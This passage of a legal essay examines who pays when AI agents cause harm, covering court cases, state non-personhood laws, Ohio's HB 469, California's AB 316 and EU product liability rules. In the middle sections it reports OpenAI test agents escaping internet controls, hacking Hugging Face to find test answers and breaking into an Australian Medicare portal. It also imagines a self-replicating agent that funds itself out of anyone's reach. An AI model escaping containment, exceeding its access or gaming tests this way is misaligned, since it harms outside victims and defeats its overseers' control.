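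A victim can also be left without compensation when it is clear who was responsible. Suppose the owner had seen a warning that the agent was flooding the wholesaler's website and had ignored it to save money. Everyone would know whom to blame, but if the shop's company was the only defendant and was bankrupt, the wholesaler would still go unpaid.

### *Moffatt* and the case that courts cope

Sceptics doubt that a legal gap exists, because courts have had little difficulty finding a defendant. They often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give these refunds after travel, as another page on its website explained, and it refused to pay.

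Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

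In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued that users could check the information themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments because it saw the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen applications. The alleged agent was the company rather than its software, so there was an ordinary defendant to sue.

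*Moffatt* rejected the excuse that the AI did it, and other defendants are unlikely to succeed by blaming a machine that cannot be sued. But the decision does not make a company automatically liable for whatever its AI does. Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so Air Canada was liable only if it owed Moffatt a duty of care and breached it. The duty was easy to find because Moffatt was a customer. Rivers then found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, mainly because the chatbot had been wrong and the airline could not explain why customers should have to double-check it.

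If other courts infer carelessness from the result so readily, the gap will be much smaller than Mukherjee and Chang fear. But a small-claims decision that binds no other court is weak support for expecting this. The wholesaler's case also differs from Moffatt's in most important respects: the wholesaler was not the shop's customer, the agent did not tell it anything false, and Air Canada could easily afford C$812.

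### OpenAI's escaped agents

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a more serious case, the best-known incident involving OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models, which got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

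Hugging Face, the direct victim, had the clearest claim against OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action for the time being. He wanted lawmakers to adapt the law instead. As a result, no court has had to decide whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face anything.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The lawsuit concerns what people at OpenAI did, so the state does not need to treat the agents as employees or show that they intended anything. California alleges that these people used a flawed environment to test models they knew were dangerous, removed safeguards that the public versions have, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that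 OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has.

If California can prove all this, ordinary law will have worked against a developer that had plenty of warning. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A judge could count far more violations, for instance by including every misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices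 and repay money it obtained improperly. But the unfair-competition law generally does not provide damages, so a win for the state might not cover what Hugging Face spent on its investigation and repairs.

In a 2026 press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, but the public will bear that cost at least until a court rules.

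The Australian incident was smaller. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute and turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

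A claimant cannot sue over a harm it has not discovered, and most of the evidence of carelessness will be in the developer's own records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past test runs. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed it until the next day. So the victim learned of the break-in almost twelve weeks after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80-odd incidents.

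Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences" for the Medicare breach. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, called for Australia to prosecute OpenAI. The company apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). No prosecution appears to have followed by early December.

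The government has instead turned to changing the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that it accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, which include considering compulsory reports of AI incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences punish a company for not stopping a wrong, so a prosecutor need not prove that anyone at the company intended it. A new offence of this type would answer Hattie's objection, but would probably come too late to apply to OpenAI's agent.

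Both incidents are cases where the defendant has money but no established legal fault. OpenAI has not disputed that the agents were its own, and nobody doubts that it could pay for the damage, but it is still unclear whether its conduct broke any existing law. Sceptics can fairly say that the law deals with most accidents this way, and that California's case may settle part of the question. But OpenAI does not yet appear to have paid anyone under a court order for what its agents did.

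### A defendant that ran out of money

Character.AI shows how liability can fail when a company lacks assets. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, let people chat with AI companions. Several families sued it over the deaths of children who had used the service. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

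Character.AI's chatbots produced conversation and did not pursue goals on their own, so they were not AI agents in the sense used here. But the lawsuits against the company show that a court's willingness to hear a claim about harm from AI does not guarantee that the defendant can pay damages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims brought by Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son had killed himself. The judge also let her pursue Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others.

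Anyone with an unpaid claim in October was in a weaker position. In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy itself are usually paid before people the company has injured, and a buyer at such an auction can usually take the business free of old claims. Insurance may add to the money available, and a claimant with a case against Google has a defendant that can certainly pay. Limited liability means Character.AI's investors don't have to cover any shortfall, just as it protects the owner of the shop.

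Character.AI presumably did not plan its bankruptcy to avoid these claims, but a firm that expected its agents to cause expensive harm could deliberately avoid paying for it by running the agents through companies that own very little.

### Agents without an owner

Victims of harm by an AI agent may sometimes have nobody to sue, argues P.A. Lopez (2026) in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, written for the AI Rights Institute, a group that campaigns on the legal status of AI. California knew whom to sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI. But Lopez imagines an agent, Lucy, that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bills from a cryptocurrency wallet only it controls. If Lucy then harms someone, the victim may not be able to find out who launched it.

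Whoever launched the agent could still be liable for negligence, so part of the problem is finding out who that was. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation started a project to give AI agents verifiable names, a little like the system that gives websites their addresses. The project will help with agents whose makers want people to trust them, but much less with an agent its maker no longer controls.

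Lopez writes that nobody has yet documented an agent like Lucy, although no current technology prevents one. For now, this is the rarest way for liability to fail, while unproven fault and missing assets have already affected real claimants. It would also be unusual because Lucy's wallet might hold enough to pay the victim. Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship and have it seized in port when its owner is absent. To do the same with Lucy, a court would need a way to take control of the wallet.

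## State laws declaring that AI is not a person

In *Moffatt*, a small-claims tribunal rejected the idea that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes. Some American legislators want to rule out that idea in advance. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted non-personhood statutes, laws declaring that AI systems are not, and may not be made, legal persons. The four laws differ a good deal in strength. None contains a rule about who pays when an AI system causes harm, though a longer bill in Ohio does.

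### From Idaho to Tennessee

In 2022, Idaho enacted the first state law declaring that AI is not a person, section 5-346. *Idaho Legislation*, by Blomquist, Long and Gladd, reproduces the law's two sentences. The first provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted ...". The second preserves the status of any municipality, corporation or other business entity that Idaho recognised as a legal person before 1 July 2022.

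The second sentence corrected a drafting mistake. Representative Tammy Nichols's original bill covered all "animals" and had no exception for companies. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that humans are animals and corporations are arguably inanimate objects. Nichols returned with a new version within a week. Her correction is a little odd too, because a company formed in 2023 had no status to preserve in July 2022. It would have to argue that Idaho already recognised companies of its kind, or that a company isn't an inanimate object, and either argument should succeed.

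Idaho's law, which doesn't define personhood, is in a chapter of the state code about who can be a party to a civil lawsuit. Its clearest effect is therefore that an AI system cannot sue or be sued in its own name.

North Dakota began with a much broader proposal. As introduced, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* would have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI, except those that already existed. Read literally, it would have prevented any new corporation from becoming a legal person, but the state's House passed it in that form in February 2023. The North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) include a letter from the sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, saying he would accept an amendment to remove corporations and government agencies from the bill.

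A Senate committee took them out and replaced the ban with an addition to the state's general definition of "person". The version that the North Dakota Legislative Assembly enacted includes individuals, organisations and governments in the term, but not AI, animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects. Liebman doesn't count this as a true non-personhood statute, because it only tells courts how to read the word "person" in other laws. A later statute could still give an AI system rights or duties.

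Utah's 2024 law is the most thorough. It forbids courts, the legislature, local councils and many agencies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI or ten other categories, among them plants, weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other person. Liebman asks whether this means one of those rights, all of them or something in between. If a single right is enough, the law conflicts with Utah's own cruelty statutes, which arguably give animals rights. If personhood requires every right, a court could give an AI system all but one and still comply. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether Utah could let the online shop's agent hold a bank account. Under Kurki's bundle theory, any law that treats personhood as all or nothing will have this problem.

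The Utah bill's definition refers to persons other than individuals, although its sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told senators that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being. And that's it". Another Utah statute counts corporations as persons, so companies presumably remain persons under the bill.

Utah's ban on the legislature recognizing personhood has little practical effect, since a later legislature can usually repeal it. The ban on courts doing so matters more. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, sued over the law in January 2025. Davis, writing for the group, calls the law an attempt "to mandate legal conclusions" that judges should reach for themselves. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the suit in May 2025 because it was not a dispute the court could decide.

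Tennessee's SB 837 became law in April 2026 as Public Chapter 781, after votes of 26–6 and 93–2 in the two chambers, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The original bill would also have defined life as the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Senate replaced the original text with a single provision that excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in Tennessee's code.

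Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' three reasons for the bill: companies had appointed robots as chief executives, people had tried to run chatbots for public office, and users of AI companions had died. The new definition affects robot executives and candidates only where a Tennessee law requires the holder of the post to be a "person". It changes very little for the families of the users who died, because they were already suing companies rather than chatbots.

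### Rivers, lakes and farm animals

The earlier laws were aimed mainly at personhood for nature and animals, not AI. Since the early 2000s, the rights-of-nature movement has campaigned for ecosystems to have legal rights, so that people can go to court on behalf of a polluted river or a shrinking lake. New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, and about fifty American municipalities have given nature some kind of right. Nichols told Idaho's senators that the farming industry had alerted her to the issue because it feared personhood for animals. Christensen's bill in North Dakota began with an article titled "What if nature became a legal person?"

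Utah's law followed a campaign by activists who wanted the state to recognise that the Great Salt Lake has a right to exist, according to Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*. A similar dispute arose in Washington state, where voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". The Regulatory Review's June 2026 essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had copied Utah's list of eleven categories that cannot be granted legal personhood, including AI.

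This origin helps explain why the enacted laws don't deal with liability. Opponents of rights for a lake worry that it could sue, and they can prevent that by denying that it is a person. With an AI agent, the worry is usually that the victim has no defendant who can pay, and denying that the agent is a person doesn't solve that problem.

### What Ohio's House Bill 469 would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, combines non-personhood provisions with liability rules. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* summarises a very similar bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

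The Ohio bill begins by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It would bar them from becoming legal persons or being considered conscious or self-aware. It would also void any attempt to marry one, which matters in practice because spouses can often make medical and financial decisions for each other.

An AI system also could not be an officer, director or manager of a company. If the shop's company named its agent as manager, the appointment would be void. The agent could presumably keep choosing the stock and setting the prices, since the clause only bars it from holding the position.

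Under the bill, AI systems could not own property. Anything they earn or manage would belong to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation". In the case of the shop, these are different people. The owner would expect to keep the money in the till, but the bill doesn't give either the owner or the firm that built the agent priority.

The main liability clause makes any harm from an AI system "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". It applies whether or not anyone misused the system, and it doesn't mention carelessness. If courts took it literally, the wholesaler could recover its $10 million from whoever employed the agent without proving that anyone had been careless, which would be a big change in the law. But under a later clause, an owner who fails to supervise an AI system may be negligent. That clause would be unnecessary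 if owners were always liable, so a court could conclude that the drafters only meant to restate ordinary law.

Developers and manufacturers would be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but not merely because a customer misused the system. The bill blurs the line between developers and owners by defining an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or has authority over an AI system. The firm that built the shop's agent might therefore count as an owner and be responsible for all harm, even without a defect. The words "directed or employed" probably prevent this reading, but claimants would still argue for it.

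*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official analysis for legislators, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. The definition covers unanticipated behaviour that nobody specifically programmed. Such behaviour causes the most trouble for negligence law, so it is a pity that the drafters did not use the definition.

The most unusual provisions concern defendants without money. Courts occasionally ignore limited liability and make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Ohio's bill would allow this in AI cases if the claimant proved one of three things:

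- Someone deliberately gave an AI-related company too little money, to avoid paying damages.
- Someone used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
- A parent company or major stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The shop's owner would probably still be safe, because a company with $50,000 is not unusual for a small online shop and a single company is not a set of layers. However, the bill also forbids using corporate "exemptions and releases from liability" to evade responsibility for direct harm from AI. If a court decided that limited liability was such an exemption, the owner might have to pay the whole $10 million. Insurance might get the wholesaler paid without that argument, but the bill does not require anyone to carry it.

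The remaining clauses require owners and developers to prioritize safety and report serious incidents. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.

Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, reports the main objections to the bill. TechNet, a trade group that includes leading AI firms, called the liability rules "an existential risk" for developers and said they were unnecessary because existing law already covers defective designs. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, supports the bill and, unlike TechNet, thinks product liability usually doesn't cover software, because software is not a tangible product. If he is right, the clause on developers may achieve little unless Ohio amends it to cover software expressly. Both thought the bill's definition of AI was far too broad,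 and Scott said it would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation.

Claggett promised amendments in November 2025. The bill was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the year, when the current General Assembly ends.

### Oklahoma and Kentucky

Oklahoma's HB 3546 is closer to the enacted laws. Its sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that "AI is a man-made tool" and should have no more rights than a hammer. LexBlog (2026) reported that the House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April, and the bill does not appear to have become law.

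In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law under which AI could not count as a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). People could not escape responsibility for criminal conduct just because they had used AI to carry it out (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). They already can't, because someone who tells an AI agent to defraud pensioners has the necessary intent, and the agent is only the means. The proposal, as Buczek describes it, doesn't deal with the difficult case of an agent that breaks into a computer when no human intended it to.

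Camuel is a Democrat. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the Idaho and Utah laws and 5 against, compared with 3 Democratic votes for and 34 against. The lopsided House votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee suggest that declaring that AI is not a person has wider appeal when sponsors present it as a way to hold companies responsible rather than as a way to keep rivers from gaining rights.

### Whether the laws close a liability gap

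In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard said his bill was necessary so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". His argument assumes that a company could escape liability if its AI system were a person, and that someone might grant AI systems personhood unless the legislature acts first.

Making an AI a legal person would not necessarily let people escape liability for what it does. A human clerk is a person, and the clerk's employer can still be liable for the clerk's actions. But Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that people who build an AI person "might be able to argue they're not responsible" for what it does.

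Personhood would hurt victims if the agent, like a subsidiary company, had debts that nobody else had to pay. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer and former federal judge, made this comparison in comments to SAN. An AI person's owner might still be liable, depending on factors such as whether the two had kept their affairs properly separate. The danger comes from limited liability, which the shop's owner can already get by forming a company, and none of the four enacted laws prevents that.

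There is little evidence that anyone is about to recognise AI systems as persons. Liebman, a law professor who works on animal rights and opposes these laws, found no court or government that had done so, except that Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, probably as a publicity stunt. Nichols conceded that nobody in Idaho was campaigning for non-human personhood and called her bill "proactive". One of her examples from elsewhere was a planned robot brothel in Texas that was supposedly about to give its robots workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had suggested doing so.

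Such a law can still be worth having as a precaution if it imposes little burden. It spares courts an argument that some defendant might otherwise try, and it stops a judge or town council from creating an AI person without the legislature. But it doesn't help the wholesaler. If the wholesaler and the shop were both in Tennessee, the wholesaler would still need a defendant who was at fault and could pay, just as it did before April 2026.

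Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer, wrote to North Dakota's legislators in 2023 to support the bill declaring that AI is not a person. He argued that people could use AI without liability if there was "no person and bank account to sue". But the law that passed only confirms that AI is not a person. It doesn't say who can be sued instead or require anyone to have money to pay a claim.

Ohio's liability clauses could have more effect, but they would work just as well without the clauses on personhood, marriage and sentience. Other legislatures have written liability rules that don't mention personhood.

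In one unusual situation, a ban might leave victims worse off. A court might want to treat Lopez's runaway agent, Lucy, like a ship and let victims claim directly against its wallet. Ohio's bill would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. A victim could still reach the money by suing whoever was responsible for Lucy, since the bill assigns the wallet to that person, but in Lopez's example nobody knows who that is.

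### Declaring that AI is not conscious

Ohio's and Missouri's bills mention consciousness, unlike the four enacted laws, and Claggett considers the point essential. He told Evans that humans differ from machines because they bear the image of God, and that the ability to speak would not make a donkey human. He also worries that courts are not ready for "fake systems that portray human activity". A jury that heard a fluent AI system explain its actions might be tempted to blame the system instead of its owner.

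That is a reasonable worry, but a rule that the owner is always liable for the harm would address it, whatever the jury thought of the system's inner life. Scott suggested that Ohio should deny *consciousness* rather than sentience, because animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers. His example shows that neither word is needed, since the law makes owners pay for dog bites without denying anything about dogs' minds.

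A declaration about consciousness could affect how people are allowed to treat AI systems. A state might one day want to forbid cruelty to them, as it does for animals, without making them persons or holding them liable. Ohio's bill would hinder such a law until the legislature changed it.

### Laws without a way to reopen the question

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, argues against permanent declarations in his essay for The Regulatory Review. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that some AI system would have inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills he reviewed has an expiry date or provides for scientific review, and none distinguishes today's systems from later ones.

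These laws are ordinary statutes, so a legislature can repeal them. North Dakota and Tennessee would only have to change a definition. Many of the laws also contain no scientific claims. A law declaring that AI is not a person can be sensible even if some AI systems are conscious, just as a state can protect animals without letting them own land.

Rost's best answer is that legislatures rarely revisit such questions, while other institutions treat the law as settled. In 1996, Congress barred a federal health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but by his account its funding fell by 96 percent and took 24 years to recover. The comparison is loose, as he acknowledges, because non-personhood laws don't affect anyone's research budget. It is stronger against a bill like Ohio's, which prescribes what officials should believe about AI minds,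 than against Tennessee's definition of a word.

He proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, trigger a review. Sponsors who care mainly about liability would lose very little by agreeing. If the ban expired, AI systems would still not be persons, because no American law makes them persons now. A state that also had a rule making owners pay could keep it permanently.

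## Rules that make people and companies answer for an AI agent's acts

An attribution rule makes a particular person or company, such as the firm that built an AI agent or the business that uses it, responsible for the agent's acts or the harm it causes. A law declaring that AI is not a person does not by itself identify whom a victim can sue. Ohio's pending HB 469 includes an attribution rule alongside its clauses on sentience and marriage. Other attribution rules range from a California statute that only removes a defense to proposals that would make developers liable for any harm their agents cause.

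### Taking away an excuse

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Legislators passed this rule as AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*. In her statement *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

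The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill gives the state's general rule that people must pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The wholesaler would therefore still have to prove that the shop's owner, the shop's company or the firm that built the agent was careless, that the carelessness caused the crash, and that a crash of this general kind was foreseeable. The statute expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also argue that somebody else was at fault.

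Courts must therefore distinguish the banned defense, that the agent acted alone, from the permitted defense that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. When an agent invents its own methods, both defenses describe the same event, and a competent lawyer will choose the permitted one. Still, the ban probably stops defendants from arguing that an agent's own decision broke the causal link between a human's carelessness and the harm, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does.

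Under a separate California rule, defendants proved careless are jointly liable for a victim's financial losses. If a jury put 80% of the blame on the shop's company and 20% on the builder, the wholesaler could collect the whole $10 million from the builder. The wholesaler would first have to overcome the usual objection to claims by strangers for purely financial loss, an objection that AB 316 does not affect.

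### Software as a product in Europe

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, which settles the question in the EU. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

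Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale, so a developer can't disclaim responsibility for what its agent learned later. While it controls the software, the developer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a safety update.

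A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but some rules make this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer may then try to disprove it. These rules matter a great deal for AI agents because the developer usually holds the logs.

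A business that only uses an agent is not its manufacturer. Alex Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. But a business that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). It cannot use its contract terms to avoid liability to an injured person. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer.

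Even if the shop and the wholesaler were in Germany, the directive would do nothing for the wholesaler. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Suppose the agent's requests also corrupted the family photographs on a retired teacher's home server. Under the directive, she could claim the restoration costs from the firm that built the agent, but the wholesaler that lost $10 million could claim nothing. The directive doesn't cover money that disappears either. ActuIA contrasts the directive's rules with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses.

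Developers also have a defence if they can prove that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. They will surely try it, since AI systems often surprise their makers. But the test is what science could have discovered, not what the firm had noticed, and agents are already known to behave unpredictably.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers writing for a product liability defence blog, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament has since passed a law, on 8 October, but that Austria's had not received a government bill by 4 December. A victim generally cannot use a directive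 against a private company until it is part of national law, so claimants in Austria may have to wait for rights that claimants in Germany already have.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will still not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge. Finland and Sweden propose to omit the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulties of proof might be enough for a presumption. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this, and expect claimants to look for the courts most favourable to them.

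### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered businesses like the wholesaler. Claimants would still have had to prove fault. But once they had shown that a defendant broke a duty meant to prevent such harm, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's behavior, as long as the connection was reasonably likely. The wholesaler might well be able to prove that the builder had left out a required safeguard, but it would find it much harder to prove that the agent would have behaved differently with one.

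The Commission announced the withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Its official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision as part of the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament, summarised by the French law firm DDG, criticised the EU for postponing its liability regime indefinitely and relying on regulation instead.

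Members of the Parliament discussed the subject again in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. It would then apply to experiments like OpenAI's, which can harm outsiders before any product is on sale. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act works mainly through duties and fines, which do not compensate victims.

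Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist in the Parliament. One problem is how to divide responsibility among the companies that may have contributed to a single AI system. According to Stanciuc, even Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

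### American courts and the chatbot as a product

U.S. courts are deciding case by case whether AI is a product. The leading ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death. The company argued that strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. The court rejected that argument on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

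Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about ideas or expressions in it. For example, a missing age check would be a matter of design, while an offensive opinion would be expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) identifies the same reasoning in earlier lawsuits over addictive social media.

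The distinction is easier to apply to AI agents than to chatbots. A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the content of its answers, but the wholesaler is complaining about 5,000 requests a minute, not about ideas. A missing limit on requests looks like a plain design defect.

Still, *Garcia* was one trial judge's decision to let a case continue, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. AI companies continue to argue that product liability law does not cover chatbots. In May 2026 Google told a California court that product liability is a poor fit for a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI faces three lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For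 'Third Party' Crime*. A more authoritative answer may come from San Francisco, where a court in February coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, described in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, proposes treating AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. That is a good reason to want somebody to be liable, but it applies poorly to smaller accidents. The shop's accident had one main victim, and the wholesaler shouldn't need to show a danger to society to recover its loss.

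Winning the argument about products would also help claimants less than the term "strict liability" suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product law changed the test for design defects. A court compares the design's risks with its usefulness, much as it would in a negligence case, and the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. Some states, including California, also let claimants rely on what ordinary consumers expect. The wholesaler can point to a request limit as an alternative design, but someone harmed by an agent's strange chain of decisions may not be able to identify any design choice that would have prevented the harm.

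*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product law already provide the basic tools, using driverless cars as its main example. It accepts that some machine behaviour may be hard to blame on either the operator or the manufacturer. A car has a fairly settled job and an established standard of safe driving, so it is an easier case than an agent told to run a shop at a profit.

### Two American bills

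The AI LEAD Act would put the product approach into federal law by classifying AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would let people sue developers for defective designs, inadequate warnings and false assurances about what a system does. Deployers, the people and businesses that use a system or offer it to others, would be liable mainly if they substantially changed it or deliberately misused it. The wholesaler's claim would therefore be against the builder, and the shop's owner, who used the agent as sold, would probably owe nothing.

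The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. Interest revived after the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

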